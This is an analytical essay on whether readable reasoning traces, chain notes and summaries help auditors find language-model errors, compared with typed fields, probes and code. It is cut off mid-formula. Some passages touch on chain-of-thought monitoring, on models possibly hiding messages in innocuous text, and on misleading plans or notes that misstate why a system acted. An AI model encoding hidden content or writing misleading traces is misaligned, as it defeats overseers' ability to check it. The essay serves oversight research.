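# Whether plain-language intermediate outputs make language-model systems easier to audit and debug

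## What intermediate outputs are and what an auditor needs from them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies now build such models into systems that look up records, write out reasoning and pass work from one model to another before they reply. An intermediate output is anything a system exposes between its input and its final answer, in words, numbers, fixed fields or code. Many researchers hold that people find and fix a system's mistakes most easily when these outputs are ordinary sentences. Others doubt this, because a readable text may misdescribe the computation behind the answer, and because a program can check numbers and fixed fields more strictly than a person can check prose.

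In an invented example, an online shop uses a language-model agent to decide refunds, and its policy allows a refund within 30 days of delivery. A customer ordered a kettle on 20 February, received it on 3 March and asked for her money back on 28 March, 25 days after delivery. The agent refuses because it counted 36 days from the order date.

### From the request to the refusal

The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. An activation is one such list, representing the model's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is all the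 text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Only the text carries information from one round to the next. (Real systems keep some activations to save time, but the model could recompute them exactly from the text.) The paper compares this to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard, adding one word at a time, with a memory that resets every ten seconds. The person would write whatever helps in the next ten seconds, which may not be what an onlooker would want to know.

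Nobody can read activations by eye, so researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to estimate one chosen property from them, such as how likely it is that the model represents this customer as eligible. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model used it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained probes on a model that analysed code for security flaws. The probes were very good at detecting whether an analysis contained a given reasoning step, but classifiers that saw only the written analysis did about as well.

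The reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer, which it can read back as it continues. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer (the design behind nearly all leading models) has to use this text as working memory when a problem is hard enough, because a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues believe that people can understand the text by default, but they grant that other relevant reasoning may never appear in it. Subtracting one date from another is easy enough that the refund agent could do it inside its activations and write nothing about it.

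Developers also chain calls to a model, so that the output of one call becomes input to the next. Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) proposed this design in *AI Chains* as a way to make work with a model more transparent and controllable. In the shop, one call might read the order file and pass a note on eligibility to a second call, which decides and writes to the customer.

Long runs can produce another intermediate output, because software replaces the older part of a conversation with something shorter when the conversation grows too long. Developers call this compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary written by the company's model, Claude. Developers can supply their own instructions when the default summary omits something a later turn needs. OpenAI's *Compaction* instead describes an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According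 to *session compaction*, a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects agents to other programs, some agent products provide a summary suitable for users to read, while others provide only start and finish signals or an encrypted result.

An auditor may be unable to see a text that matters a great deal to the system, such as a reasoning trace. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface can read at most a summary of the model's reasoning. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back on the next turn. Li and colleagues sort what an observer may see into activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as this summary, and the explanation in the user interface. They warn that summarizing can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

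### Text in use and text after the fact

The reasoning trace, the note between the two calls and the stored summary all affect what the system does next. If the note gives the wrong number of days, the second call will probably refuse the refund because of it. The email justifying the refusal to the customer comes afterwards, as does an activation explanation, which is an English description of an activation written by a separate model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes this the main difference between activation explanations and reasoning traces, on the grounds that the explanation "never influences what the monitored model does". A mistake in the email or the activation explanation can mislead whoever reads it but, unlike a mistake in the trace or the note, can't cause the wrong refusal.

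Anthropic's summary of the reasoning is in the same category as the email, though it looks like a trace, because the model gets back the encrypted copy of the reasoning rather than the summary. A false statement in the summary therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning was faulty.

A model can write out a calculation and then answer on other grounds, so text that the system could use may have no effect. Finding out requires a counterfactual test, which involves changing one thing in the input or the trace, running the model again and observing whether the output changes. Output text can also become an input later. If the shop files the email in the customer's record and another agent reads the record next week, a false justification in the email could cause the next mistake.

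### Four jobs

An auditor wants to know whether a system behaves acceptably, and an engineer debugging it wants to make it do so. Between them they have four jobs:

- Noticing the error, which here means realizing that the refusal was wrong.
- Locating it, or error localization: naming the step in which it first occurs. The comparison with 30 is fine, given 36. The fault is in the count.
- Diagnosing its cause. Perhaps the agent's instructions never mention which date starts the clock, or perhaps the lookup tool returned only the order date.
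- Repairing it, so that the next customer gets the right answer. Changing 36 to 25 in the note would rescue this customer and leave the cause in place.

Doing one of these jobs well does not guarantee doing the next one well. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) separated several of them in an experiment with human readers, who had to find the faulty step and then choose the type of error, such as a wrong calculation or a wrong premise. The refund agent's subtraction is correct but its premise is wrong, so a reader who only rechecks the arithmetic will miss the error.

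Faults are also hard to locate because the step where a text goes wrong may not be the step that determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a step matters by rerunning a model many times from just before the step and from just after it, then comparing how often the model reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model generated a sentence about a possible error in the setup, which had no effect. It later generated a similarly worded sentence about possibly misplacing point A, which raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. The wording gives a reader little basis for telling which sentence mattered.

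### Four properties

Readability is how easily a person can follow a text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call this "legibility" in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* and score it from 0 to 4. A trace can score 4 even if its reasoning is confused or has no bearing on the answer. "Let me look at this refund request carefully" is easy to read but has none of the other three properties. Emmons and colleagues separately score whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer, and a trace in a foreign language may well contain it.

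Plausibility is how convincing a text is to its reader as an explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as independent of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. Ten pages of irrelevant formulas are plausible to a manager who cannot follow them but takes them for rigour. A plausible text can also fool a careful reader. One model in Li and colleagues' study claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program overrun its memory. Three judging models, which could see the code and the reference answer, all accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it because the functions in question all stop at the same null character.

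Faithfulness is how accurately a text describes the computation that produced the output. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but adds ten to every intermediate number it writes down and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. An exact log of a refund decision written in a private code like this would be faithful, but nobody without the key could follow it, be convinced by it or predict anything from it.

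An auditor cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, people who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its decision, so their judgment of the explanation measures its plausibility. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses some information. That seems right for debugging, where an engineer needs an explanation accurate enough to find the fault.

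Monitorability is how well a reader can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from the intermediate output. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), one such property is whether an action might be harmful. An output can be monitorable without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that supposedly highlights the words its model relied on, but the highlights fall on random content words when the model is right and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation will catch more errors, even though the highlights don't show what the model relied on.

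Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the idea exact. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning trace and Y the property of interest, say whether the refund decision breaks policy. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads prompt and trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt alone. They prove that

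0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has the prompt. A trace that merely restates the request gives no uplift. Nor is it enough for the trace to be informative about the output in general: it might settle how politely the agent phrases its email and carry no information about eligibility.

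Real readers do worse than the best possible reader for two reasons. They may misjudge what the model will do given its trace, or they may predict the action correctly but misjudge whether it has the property. Anwar and colleagues call the first problem the information gap and the second elicitation error. A new clerk who reads "36 days" will correctly expect a refusal. But if he does not know that the days are counted from delivery, he will also think the refusal is correct, a mistake that clearer prose would not prevent.

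In a security study, Li and colleagues suppressed the direction in a model's activations that a probe had tied to one reasoning step. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the step mattered to the answer. But the study's three judging models gave exactly the right label only 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time.

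### One state in three forms

Suppose the shop records the agent's state just before the refusal, and can do so in any of these forms:

| Form | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Short vector | [0.12, −1.87, 0.44, 2.03] |
| Typed fields with a probability | days_elapsed: 36; window_days: 30; eligible: false; p_eligible: 0.08 |
| Sentence | "The customer ordered the kettle 36 days ago and the refund window is 30 days, so she does not qualify." |

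A person can't use the vector without tools. A probe could score every refund case overnight and flag those where the agent's internal state doesn't match its decision. The agent represents this customer as ineligible and refuses her refund, so the probe would not flag her case. A probe for "counted from the order date" might catch the mistake, but someone would have to suspect it first.

Typed fields are a kind of structured output, meaning intermediate output in a fixed format. Their great advantage is that ordinary software can check them. One line of code can confirm that 36 is more than 30 and that "eligible" is therefore false. Another could compare 36 with the delivery record and catch this mistake every time it occurs, without human review. But the engineer who writes that second line has to know already that the count should start at delivery, because "days_elapsed: 36" doesn't show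 where the count began. The probability helps staff pick out borderline cases for review, but they would not pick out this case, because its probability is only 0.08.

Anyone who knows the policy can spot the mistake from the word "ordered" in the sentence, even if nobody thought to make a field for that kind of fault. But the sentence doesn't show how sure the agent was. The word "so" also presents the 36 days as the reason for refusing, when the agent may have reacted to an old complaint in the customer's file. Checking ten thousand such sentences requires either a lot of reading or a second model, which makes errors of its own.

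The sentence has an advantage here partly because it mentions the starting date. A field reading "counted_from: order_date" would reveal the mistake equally well, and the sentence "she is outside the refund window" would hide it. A fair comparison of formats has to give the same information in each.

### The claim

Advocates usually make the case less precisely. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that monitoring reasoning traces makes it possible to identify flawed reasoning before a system acts, but grants that traces may not perfectly reflect the computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating activations into English and contrasts text that people can read directly with the output of earlier tools, which trained researchers have to interpret. Neither specifies who is reading, what the alternative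 is, or what task the reader has to do.

A testable version of the claim is that, given the same run, the same information about it and the same time, a person who receives the intermediate output as sentences will do a specific job better than a person who receives it as numbers, typed fields or code, without raising more false alarms. The answer may depend on the alternative format, the reader and the job. Almost anyone will do better with sentences than with a raw vector, but a well-chosen set of fields is much harder to beat. A refund clerk knows the policy but cannot write a database query, an engineer may be able to write the query but not know the policy, and an outside auditor may see only a provider's summary. Sentences could be the best way for the clerk to notice a bad refusal but a poor way for the engineer to count how many there have been. Editing the text to repair an error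 works only if the system goes on to use that text; otherwise, the edit corrects the record but the customer still gets no refund.

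## Three views on readable text as a tool for finding errors

The case for plain language begins with the reader. The person in the online shop most likely to recognize a bad refusal is a clerk who handles refunds all day, and the clerk can already read English. From there the argument needs four premises:

- Sentences need no decoding. Someone has to train a probe for each property it reads and teach people what its scores mean, but a clerk can start on a sentence at once.
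- The vocabulary is open. Nobody has to decide in advance what a sentence may mention.
- Knowing the subject is enough. A doctor can object to a statement about a drug without knowing what an activation is.
- The reader can fix what she reads, by changing a wrong statement and running the system again from that point.

If all this is true, people who don't yet know what went wrong should get intermediate outputs as sentences. The premise about fixing errors doesn't hold for text the system never uses. That is probably why defenders of this view write mostly about chains of calls and agents with written memories, and less about explanations a model produces afterwards.

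### An early study with 20 people

Wu and colleagues made an early version of this case in *AI Chains*. They argued that with an ordinary prompt box, any change of wording might fix a bad answer, so the user doesn't know what to try. One participant said, "Too much freedom can be a curse." They proposed having the model do less in each call and showing the user every intermediate result.

One task was to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into a friendly review with advice on each problem. One model call split the feedback into separate problems, such as too much text on the slides. Another suggested remedies for each problem, and the last combined everything into a paragraph. Participants saw a flow chart of the calls and the text passing between them, and could open any step to see its full prompt. They could reword a step's instructions or edit the text between steps. At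 the end of the session they could also add, remove and reconnect steps.

The 20 participants included software engineers, linguists, designers and data analysts, but no machine-learning specialists, and half of them had never written a prompt. Each did one task twice, once with the chain and once with a plain prompt box connected to the same model. Half the tasks were reviews and half were sets of English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Afterwards the participants rated both interfaces on a seven-point scale:

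| Average rating | Chain | Plain prompt box |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me think through the task | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Gave me control | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Was transparent | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Result matched the goal | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Two outside raters, who didn't know which interface had produced which result, preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time. In the logs, participants using the prompt box reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time, hoping for a better result, compared with 36% with the chain. When they did make changes, 77% of their edits with the chain refined text the model had already written, compared with 41% with the prompt box, where they more often discarded the output.

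Participants debugged in ways similar to programmers. Some treated each step as a unit test, a check on one small part of a program, and deleted flashcard topics unrelated to travel before the next call could write sentences about them. Others compared parallel branches. One noticed that the keyword "accommodation" led to better sentences than "topics related to public transportation", which suggested shortening the second to "public transportation". Some changed one thing and checked how it affected the final result. For example, one participant renamed "types of interactions" to "places where conversation might occur" and got cards grouped by airport, restaurant and street. However, nine participants found the chain more complex and harder to learn, and four weren't sure how a change in one place would affect the final result.

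This is decent evidence that people will edit intermediate text if they can, and that doing so helps them get what they want, but much weaker evidence that the text needs to be in sentences. Both interfaces used English, so the study compared visible steps with a single box, and splitting the task may have improved the model's work whether or not anyone read the steps. Wu and colleagues didn't plant errors and count how many of them participants caught, and a high rating for transparency shows only that participants felt they understood. The closest they came to comparing formats was during design, when two pilot users of an early prototype that put the intermediate data in table columns said that editing cells felt unnatural, and the team went back to running text.

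In a small case study in the same paper, the chain rewrote faulty chart specifications from JSON, a format of nested labels and values, into English before looking for the broken design rule. It found the rule in all five test cases but produced a useful fix in only two. When the model did everything in a single call, it made at most one correct diagnosis.

### Agents that keep their beliefs in sentences

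Writers on AI safety forums have extended the argument from chains to whole agents. In an essay for a contest on AI risk, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a language agent as a language model plus files that store beliefs, goals, plans and observations as sentences. A program feeds those sentences back to the model whenever the agent acts. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each character's program records what happens, has the model score memories for importance and then writes a plan for the day. One character, Sam Moore, starts the day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it persuading his neighbours to support him.

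Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the files state the agent's beliefs and goals and the program makes the agent act on them, so a person who reads the files can learn what the agent will do and why. An overseer, perhaps a weaker model, can stop a dangerous plan before the agent acts on it. They accept that the language model inside the agent is opaque, but neurons are opaque too, and people still explain one another's behavior well enough by their beliefs and desires. They think language agents should lower estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI by about a factor of ten, although part of that reduction comes from being able to give such agents their goals in English.

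One worry is that the model might acquire aims of its own and write misleading plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that nobody tells the model that its output drives an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. They add that any scheme lasting more than one call would have to be stored in the memory file, where people could read it. Their first argument is weaker now, because developers routinely describe an agent's tools and task in the model's instructions. The argument about memory is better, but it holds only if the sentences in the file mean what they appear to mean.

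Other advocates also acknowledge the limits of readable text. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* calls it "an enormous benefit" that such systems summarize their processing in English, but warns that training might push a model towards hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It also expects capable agents to produce far more text than anyone could or would want to read. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* estimates a 20% chance that language models will do the planning for the first systems able to automate all cognitive work, if such systems arrive before 2030. It argues that even these systems "are not safe by default", and that people will need extremely reliable ways to supervise text.

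*An explanation for every token* describes a method meant to make each token choice depend on a written explanation. One model proposes the five likeliest next tokens, and a second model has to write an explanation before choosing one of them. In a test question about the capital of France, the first model gave over 99% probability to starting the answer with "The". The second model wrote that an assistant wouldn't start that way, and picked "Paris". In the post's tests, the choice always matched the explanation, but the method ran 100 to 1,000 times slower and often produced worse answers.

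This helps an auditor, who can work out each choice from the text alone. But the explanation in the example is bad, because "The capital of France is Paris" is a perfectly good answer. The method ties the token to the explanation but doesn't show what led the second model to write that explanation.

### How good prose leads readers astray

Critics of plain language mostly grant that it is easy to read. They object to what people conclude from it, an inference that usually goes by too fast to notice:

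1. The text reads well.
2. So it states what the system represents.
3. So it states what caused the output.

In the shop, the clerk reads that the customer ordered the kettle 36 days ago "so she does not qualify". He finds this clear and concludes that the agent represents the elapsed time as 36 days and that it refused for this reason, but he could be wrong about each of these three things.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes pages of text even for small problems. They suspect that people read only a few parts, see phrases a person might use while solving the problem, and decide that the whole text sounds plausible. These readers would miss any contradictions in the parts they skipped.

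The simplest case where good prose doesn't show what a system represents is when a separate component writes it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its training rewards it for resembling what a person would write, and never checks its sentences against what the model did. A natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turns an activation into English and back, partly addresses this problem, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every claim in the English is correct.

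Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* goes further and treats pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, on the grounds that persuasion is a goal of the explainer, not a property of the explanation.

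Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply to debugging. The first is to avoid scoring explanations by how well they match the reasons people consider correct, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. A faithful account of the kettle refusal would contain the wrong starting date, while an account that counted the days properly would look better but hide the bug. The second is to treat any claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" as unproven until somebody tests it. Researchers once made this claim about attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on each word, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights explain its decisions. The same caution applies to agents that keep their beliefs in files.

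Testing is hard, however, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests in use, none of which they endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Yet an agent that miscounts the days and an agent that dislikes repeat complainers would both refuse the kettle refund.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On this assumption, an explanation that changes completely when the customer's name changes, while the decision stays the same, is suspect.
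- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A tester can then delete the supposedly important words and see whether the decision changes. But the delivery date and the policy matter only in combination.

Each assumption is better at exposing a false explanation than at confirming a true one.

### When people misreport their own reasons

An explanation can also give the wrong cause even if it mentions only things that the system really represents. The classic evidence comes from people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When somebody got stuck, Maier walked by and casually set a cord swinging. The person typically tied a weight to one cord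 and turned it into a pendulum within 45 seconds.

Maier then asked people how they had thought of the idea. They answered that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the hint. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had played no part.

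In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

In the study closest to the problem with explanations, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name items such as a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer (for detergent, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Both statements may well be true, but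 the students gave these better-sounding reasons instead of the real cause.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for the cause of a choice often consult a general theory about what causes such choices rather than a memory of what happened. This explains why their reports are sometimes right: the theory works when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If language models produce explanations in a similar way, their explanations will be most accurate in ordinary cases and least accurate in strange ones, which makes them less useful for debugging.

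There are reasons to be cautious about the analogy. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Philosophers also still disagree about how to interpret the findings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics who cite the stocking study confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning and looking back. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the right-hand pair appealed to her.

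The shoppers also gave their reasons after choosing, so they are more like the refund agent writing its email to the customer than like an agent writing a reasoning trace.

### The objection to reading traces as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues object to the trace, meaning the raw text between question and answer, and to the habit of calling it thinking. Their objection doesn't cover summaries written for users. It also doesn't cover tool calls, which must mean something outside the model because other software acts on them.

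Their argument starts from how developers train reasoning models. In the standard recipe, a checker looks at the final answer, and training then makes whatever text led to correct answers more likely. Nothing rewards the text for being true or for following logically. So the text only has to raise the chance of a right answer, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of it as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. If T is the task, PA the added text, LLM(·) the model's answer and Sol(y, T) the statement that y solves T, the addition is useful when

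P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T)).

This inequality doesn't require PA to be accurate, relevant or even in a human language. In support, the paper cites experiments in which models did well after training on mazes paired with traces from other mazes.

They apply this to the well-known moment when R1 wrote "aha" while solving a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just realized something, but they argue that the model's next round of computation differs from the last only in having one more token in its input, so the word is not evidence of a sudden insight. They accept that some passages may be readable as reasoning, but think this "may be accidental" and could disappear with more training on outcomes. In their view, polishing the text to look human does harm because it makes wrong answers more convincing. They want trust to come from checking the solution.

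This seems right as an argument that a sensible trace doesn't prove the answer is correct, but it shows less about auditing. A text can fail as a logical derivation and still reveal that the agent counted from the order date, and monitorability requires only that. Even if training ignores what the text says, the words may still keep the meanings they had in the human writing the model first learned from. Checking the solution works well for a maze, where a program can follow the path, but no comparable program can tell whether an agent's plan for a customer was fair or served some second purpose.

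### Forcing the computation through language

If the real work happens outside the text, one response is to make it pass through text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised this idea in a comment under the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it internally represents. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explained in January 2022 that contestants had to imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. They had to find a way to train it to report truthfully whether a robber had taken the diamond, even when someone had tampered with the cameras.

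Kaplan suggested replacing some of a network's activations with natural language, so that certain layers could pass information to the next layer only in words. People would check that the language was meaningful and concise, and would train AI systems to do the same on a larger scale. They might also require that changing an input change the output in a sensible way. Other models would paraphrase the text between layers to remove any code hidden in the choice of words. Kaplan expected a heavy loss of efficiency, and thought much would depend on how capable each part of the network between two stretches of text was allowed to be. He also recognized that a very large system might behave badly even if every step made sense.

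Another commenter replied that the proposal covered two different projects. In the first, developers would train each part to carry out a process that people understand and endorse, and expect good results because the process is good. The commenter considered this safe but limited in what it could achieve. In the second, developers would put language between the parts and train the whole system for good results. Each sentence would still make sense on its own, but people would not know why the process worked, and the system might use the text in ways its wording didn't suggest. If the system then behaved badly, the behaviour would be a direct product of the training. The commenter preferred to start from a process people understand and carefully add small pieces they don't, and was wary of starting with an opaque system and adding controls such as paraphrasing.

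Kaplan's design guarantees that the text has effects, a guarantee most reasoning traces lack, but the reply shows that an auditor also needs the text to mean what it appears to mean. Suppose a shop trains its two refund calls together, rewarding them only for low costs. The note between them might come to read "customer seems patient" whenever the first call has found someone unlikely to appeal. The sentence is readable and causes the refusal, but a clerk who takes it at face value will misunderstand why the shop refused the refund.

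### What a program can check

A further group of researchers and engineers would rather not settle what prose means if they can avoid it. Designers of structured reasoners, which fill in typed steps, and of belief trackers, which keep a probability for each hypothesis, start from something like these premises:

- A program checks every record, gives the same verdict each time and costs almost nothing to run again.
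- A field has one agreed meaning, whereas a sentence can be ambiguous and two sentences can make the same claim in different words.
- A required field shows when something is missing, whereas fluent prose can leave out the starting date without any visible gap.
- An exact value can go straight into a comparison with an outside record.
- A well-written paragraph can win a reader's trust through its style, and a row of values has less style to do it with.

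They conclude that system builders should put everything a program can check into fields, numbers or code, and keep sentences for the rest. Kambhampati and colleagues support part of this by pointing out that a solver can formally verify traces in a fixed format, while nobody knows how to verify R1's monologues. Some of the plain-language projects already rely on structure. Each step in *AI Chains* specifies whether it produces a single item or a list, and the second model in *An explanation for every token* gives its reasons in prose but its choice as a number, which makes it easy to compare the two.

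### Questions that divide the views

- When sentences, typed fields, numbers and code carry the same information, which of them lets people or models find the most errors?
- Does reading a system's reasoning help people reject wrong answers, or does it mainly make them readier to accept any answer?
- When someone changes a statement in a reasoning trace, does the answer change in the way the statement's ordinary meaning implies?
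- How can anyone tell whether an English description of an activation is true, when nobody can read the activation directly?
- Can a person or a model with the full written log of a long run name the step where it first went wrong?
- Do the words in a trace keep their ordinary meaning after developers train the model hard for correct answers?

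## How sentences compare with numbers, typed fields and code

Few published studies give people the same information in different formats and count how many errors they find in each. Most change more than the format, such as the model's training or which part of the system does the arithmetic, and most measure whether the system completes its task rather than whether a person can find its mistakes. They still help show which faults a format exposes or hides.

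### Reasoning in named steps

The mildest kind of structure keeps ordinary phrases but puts them into named steps. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small model to write its reasoning to look like the log of a Python program. Each step has an input, an output and a name from a short list. In a word problem about the free seats in an auditorium, the `analyze_input` step splits the question into four statements. Then `convert_to_equations` returns equations such as "occupied_seats = total_seats * 2/5", and repeated `simplify_equation` steps lead to the answer, 250.

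The model writes every output of this program itself, just as it would write a sentence, and no computer runs the program. The trace is therefore no more certain to be faithful than ordinary prose, but its layout lets software load it into a table and search it. Leng and colleagues call such a search an audit.

One audit experiment used medical scores, where the model reads a patient's notes and adds up points according to a list of rules. A complete trace evaluates each rule once, so the number of evaluation steps should equal the number of rules. In the paper's opening example, the model uses the wrong measurement for one rule, skips another and never checks the units for a third. The final score is still right, so anyone who checked only answers would miss all three flaws, and training that rewards right answers would reinforce them.

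| Audit of rule-based scores | Traces that fail | Correct answers if the trace fails | Correct answers if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data-extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| One evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |

Failing an audit is a warning, since it roughly halves the chance of a right answer, but more than half of the traces that pass still end in a wrong answer, so passing is weak reassurance. The figures in the last row imply that the addition audit flags about a quarter of the wrong answers and an eighth of the right ones.

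The audits miss so many errors because a model can carry out every required step but do it badly. When Leng and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to use the format, it failed the step-counting audits less than 2% of the time, but it got only 31% of the rule-based scores right because the values in its traces were wrong. A nurse comparing the trace with the patient's notes might have noticed the errors. Audits can also flag harmless discrepancies. On scores that use a formula, 49% of traces failed a check for exact arithmetic, with no effect on accuracy, probably because the grading allowed small rounding errors.

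Leng and colleagues also built an audit that needs no hand-written checks. It learns which sequences of step names are common and flags unusual ones. On the formula task, their model was right in 72% of the least typical third of traces and 97% of the most typical third. But with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule-based task, accuracy was lower on the typical traces (32% against 46%), though the difference could be chance. If a model usually gets a task wrong, a typical trace is likely to be wrong.

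The format didn't lower the model's average score. Across ten benchmarks, the model averaged 59.9%, compared with 59.1% for one that Leng and colleagues trained in the same stages with free-text reasoning. The model using the format did better on rule-based medical scores (43.2% against 38.4%) and worse on graduate-level science questions (34.3% against 38.4%). Leng and colleagues showed that software can find flaws in named steps. They didn't have any person or model look for flaws in the free-text traces, so the study doesn't show how many more flaws the software finds than a careful reader of prose would.

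The online shop would not have to guess in advance that the refund agent might count from the order date. It would only have to list the steps of the correct procedure, including looking up the delivery date, and flag every refusal that lacks that step. But the check would miss the error if the agent wrote the step and filled in the order date.

### Code that produces the answer

A stricter design makes the record run. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided the work in two. A language model translates the question into code, and an ordinary program executes the code to get the answer. For the kettle, the code might include this line:

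`eligible = (today - order_date).days <= 30`

When the intermediate output is code that a program runs, the record itself causes the decision. The same code gives the same result every time, and replacing `order_date` with `delivery_date` turns the refusal into a refund, so an auditor doesn't need a counterfactual test to find out whether the line matters. Faults are also easier to locate, because if the program that runs the code is reliable and the input data are right, the fault must be in the translation into code.

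However, the code doesn't show why the model chose the order date. The model may have misread the policy or copied a line from another shop's rules, and the translation happens inside the model like any other output. The University of Pennsylvania's project page for *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists making the translation stage interpretable as an open challenge. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has the same design but uses logic solvers, claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". In the kettle case, most of an auditor's concerns would be about whether the formulation is correct.

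Newer systems try to repair bad translations. *SymbolLKG* (2026) first turns the problem into a graph of entities and constraints and then into code for a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again. The paper calls the resulting trust and interpretability "fundamentally unattainable" through ordinary reasoning text alone. That claim is too strong, because the loop only catches errors that stop the code from running, and code that counts from the wrong date still runs.

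*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious. Because translation can introduce errors, it relaxes strict logic and searches for the point where a chain of reasoning breaks. It can also turn the formal chain back into short English, so the refund clerk could read the line about the order date and object to it without knowing Python. However, she would be relying on a second translation to be accurate.

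Some policies are also hard to translate into code. A rule that a refund is due when an item arrives "in poor condition" requires someone to decide what counts as poor. The code can record the decision, for instance as `poor_condition = false`, but the reasons for it are lost unless the model writes them down elsewhere.

### A probability for each possibility

A line of code like the one above treats its inputs as known. Agents often have to act on facts they can't observe, and then an auditor also wants to know how sure the agent was. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) track this uncertainty outside the language model. A small program stores a probability for every possible hidden state and updates the probabilities after each observation. The language model receives only the current probabilities, not the history behind them, and picks an action.

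The revision takes two steps. If b(s) is the current probability of state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a turns state s into state s′, the program first predicts

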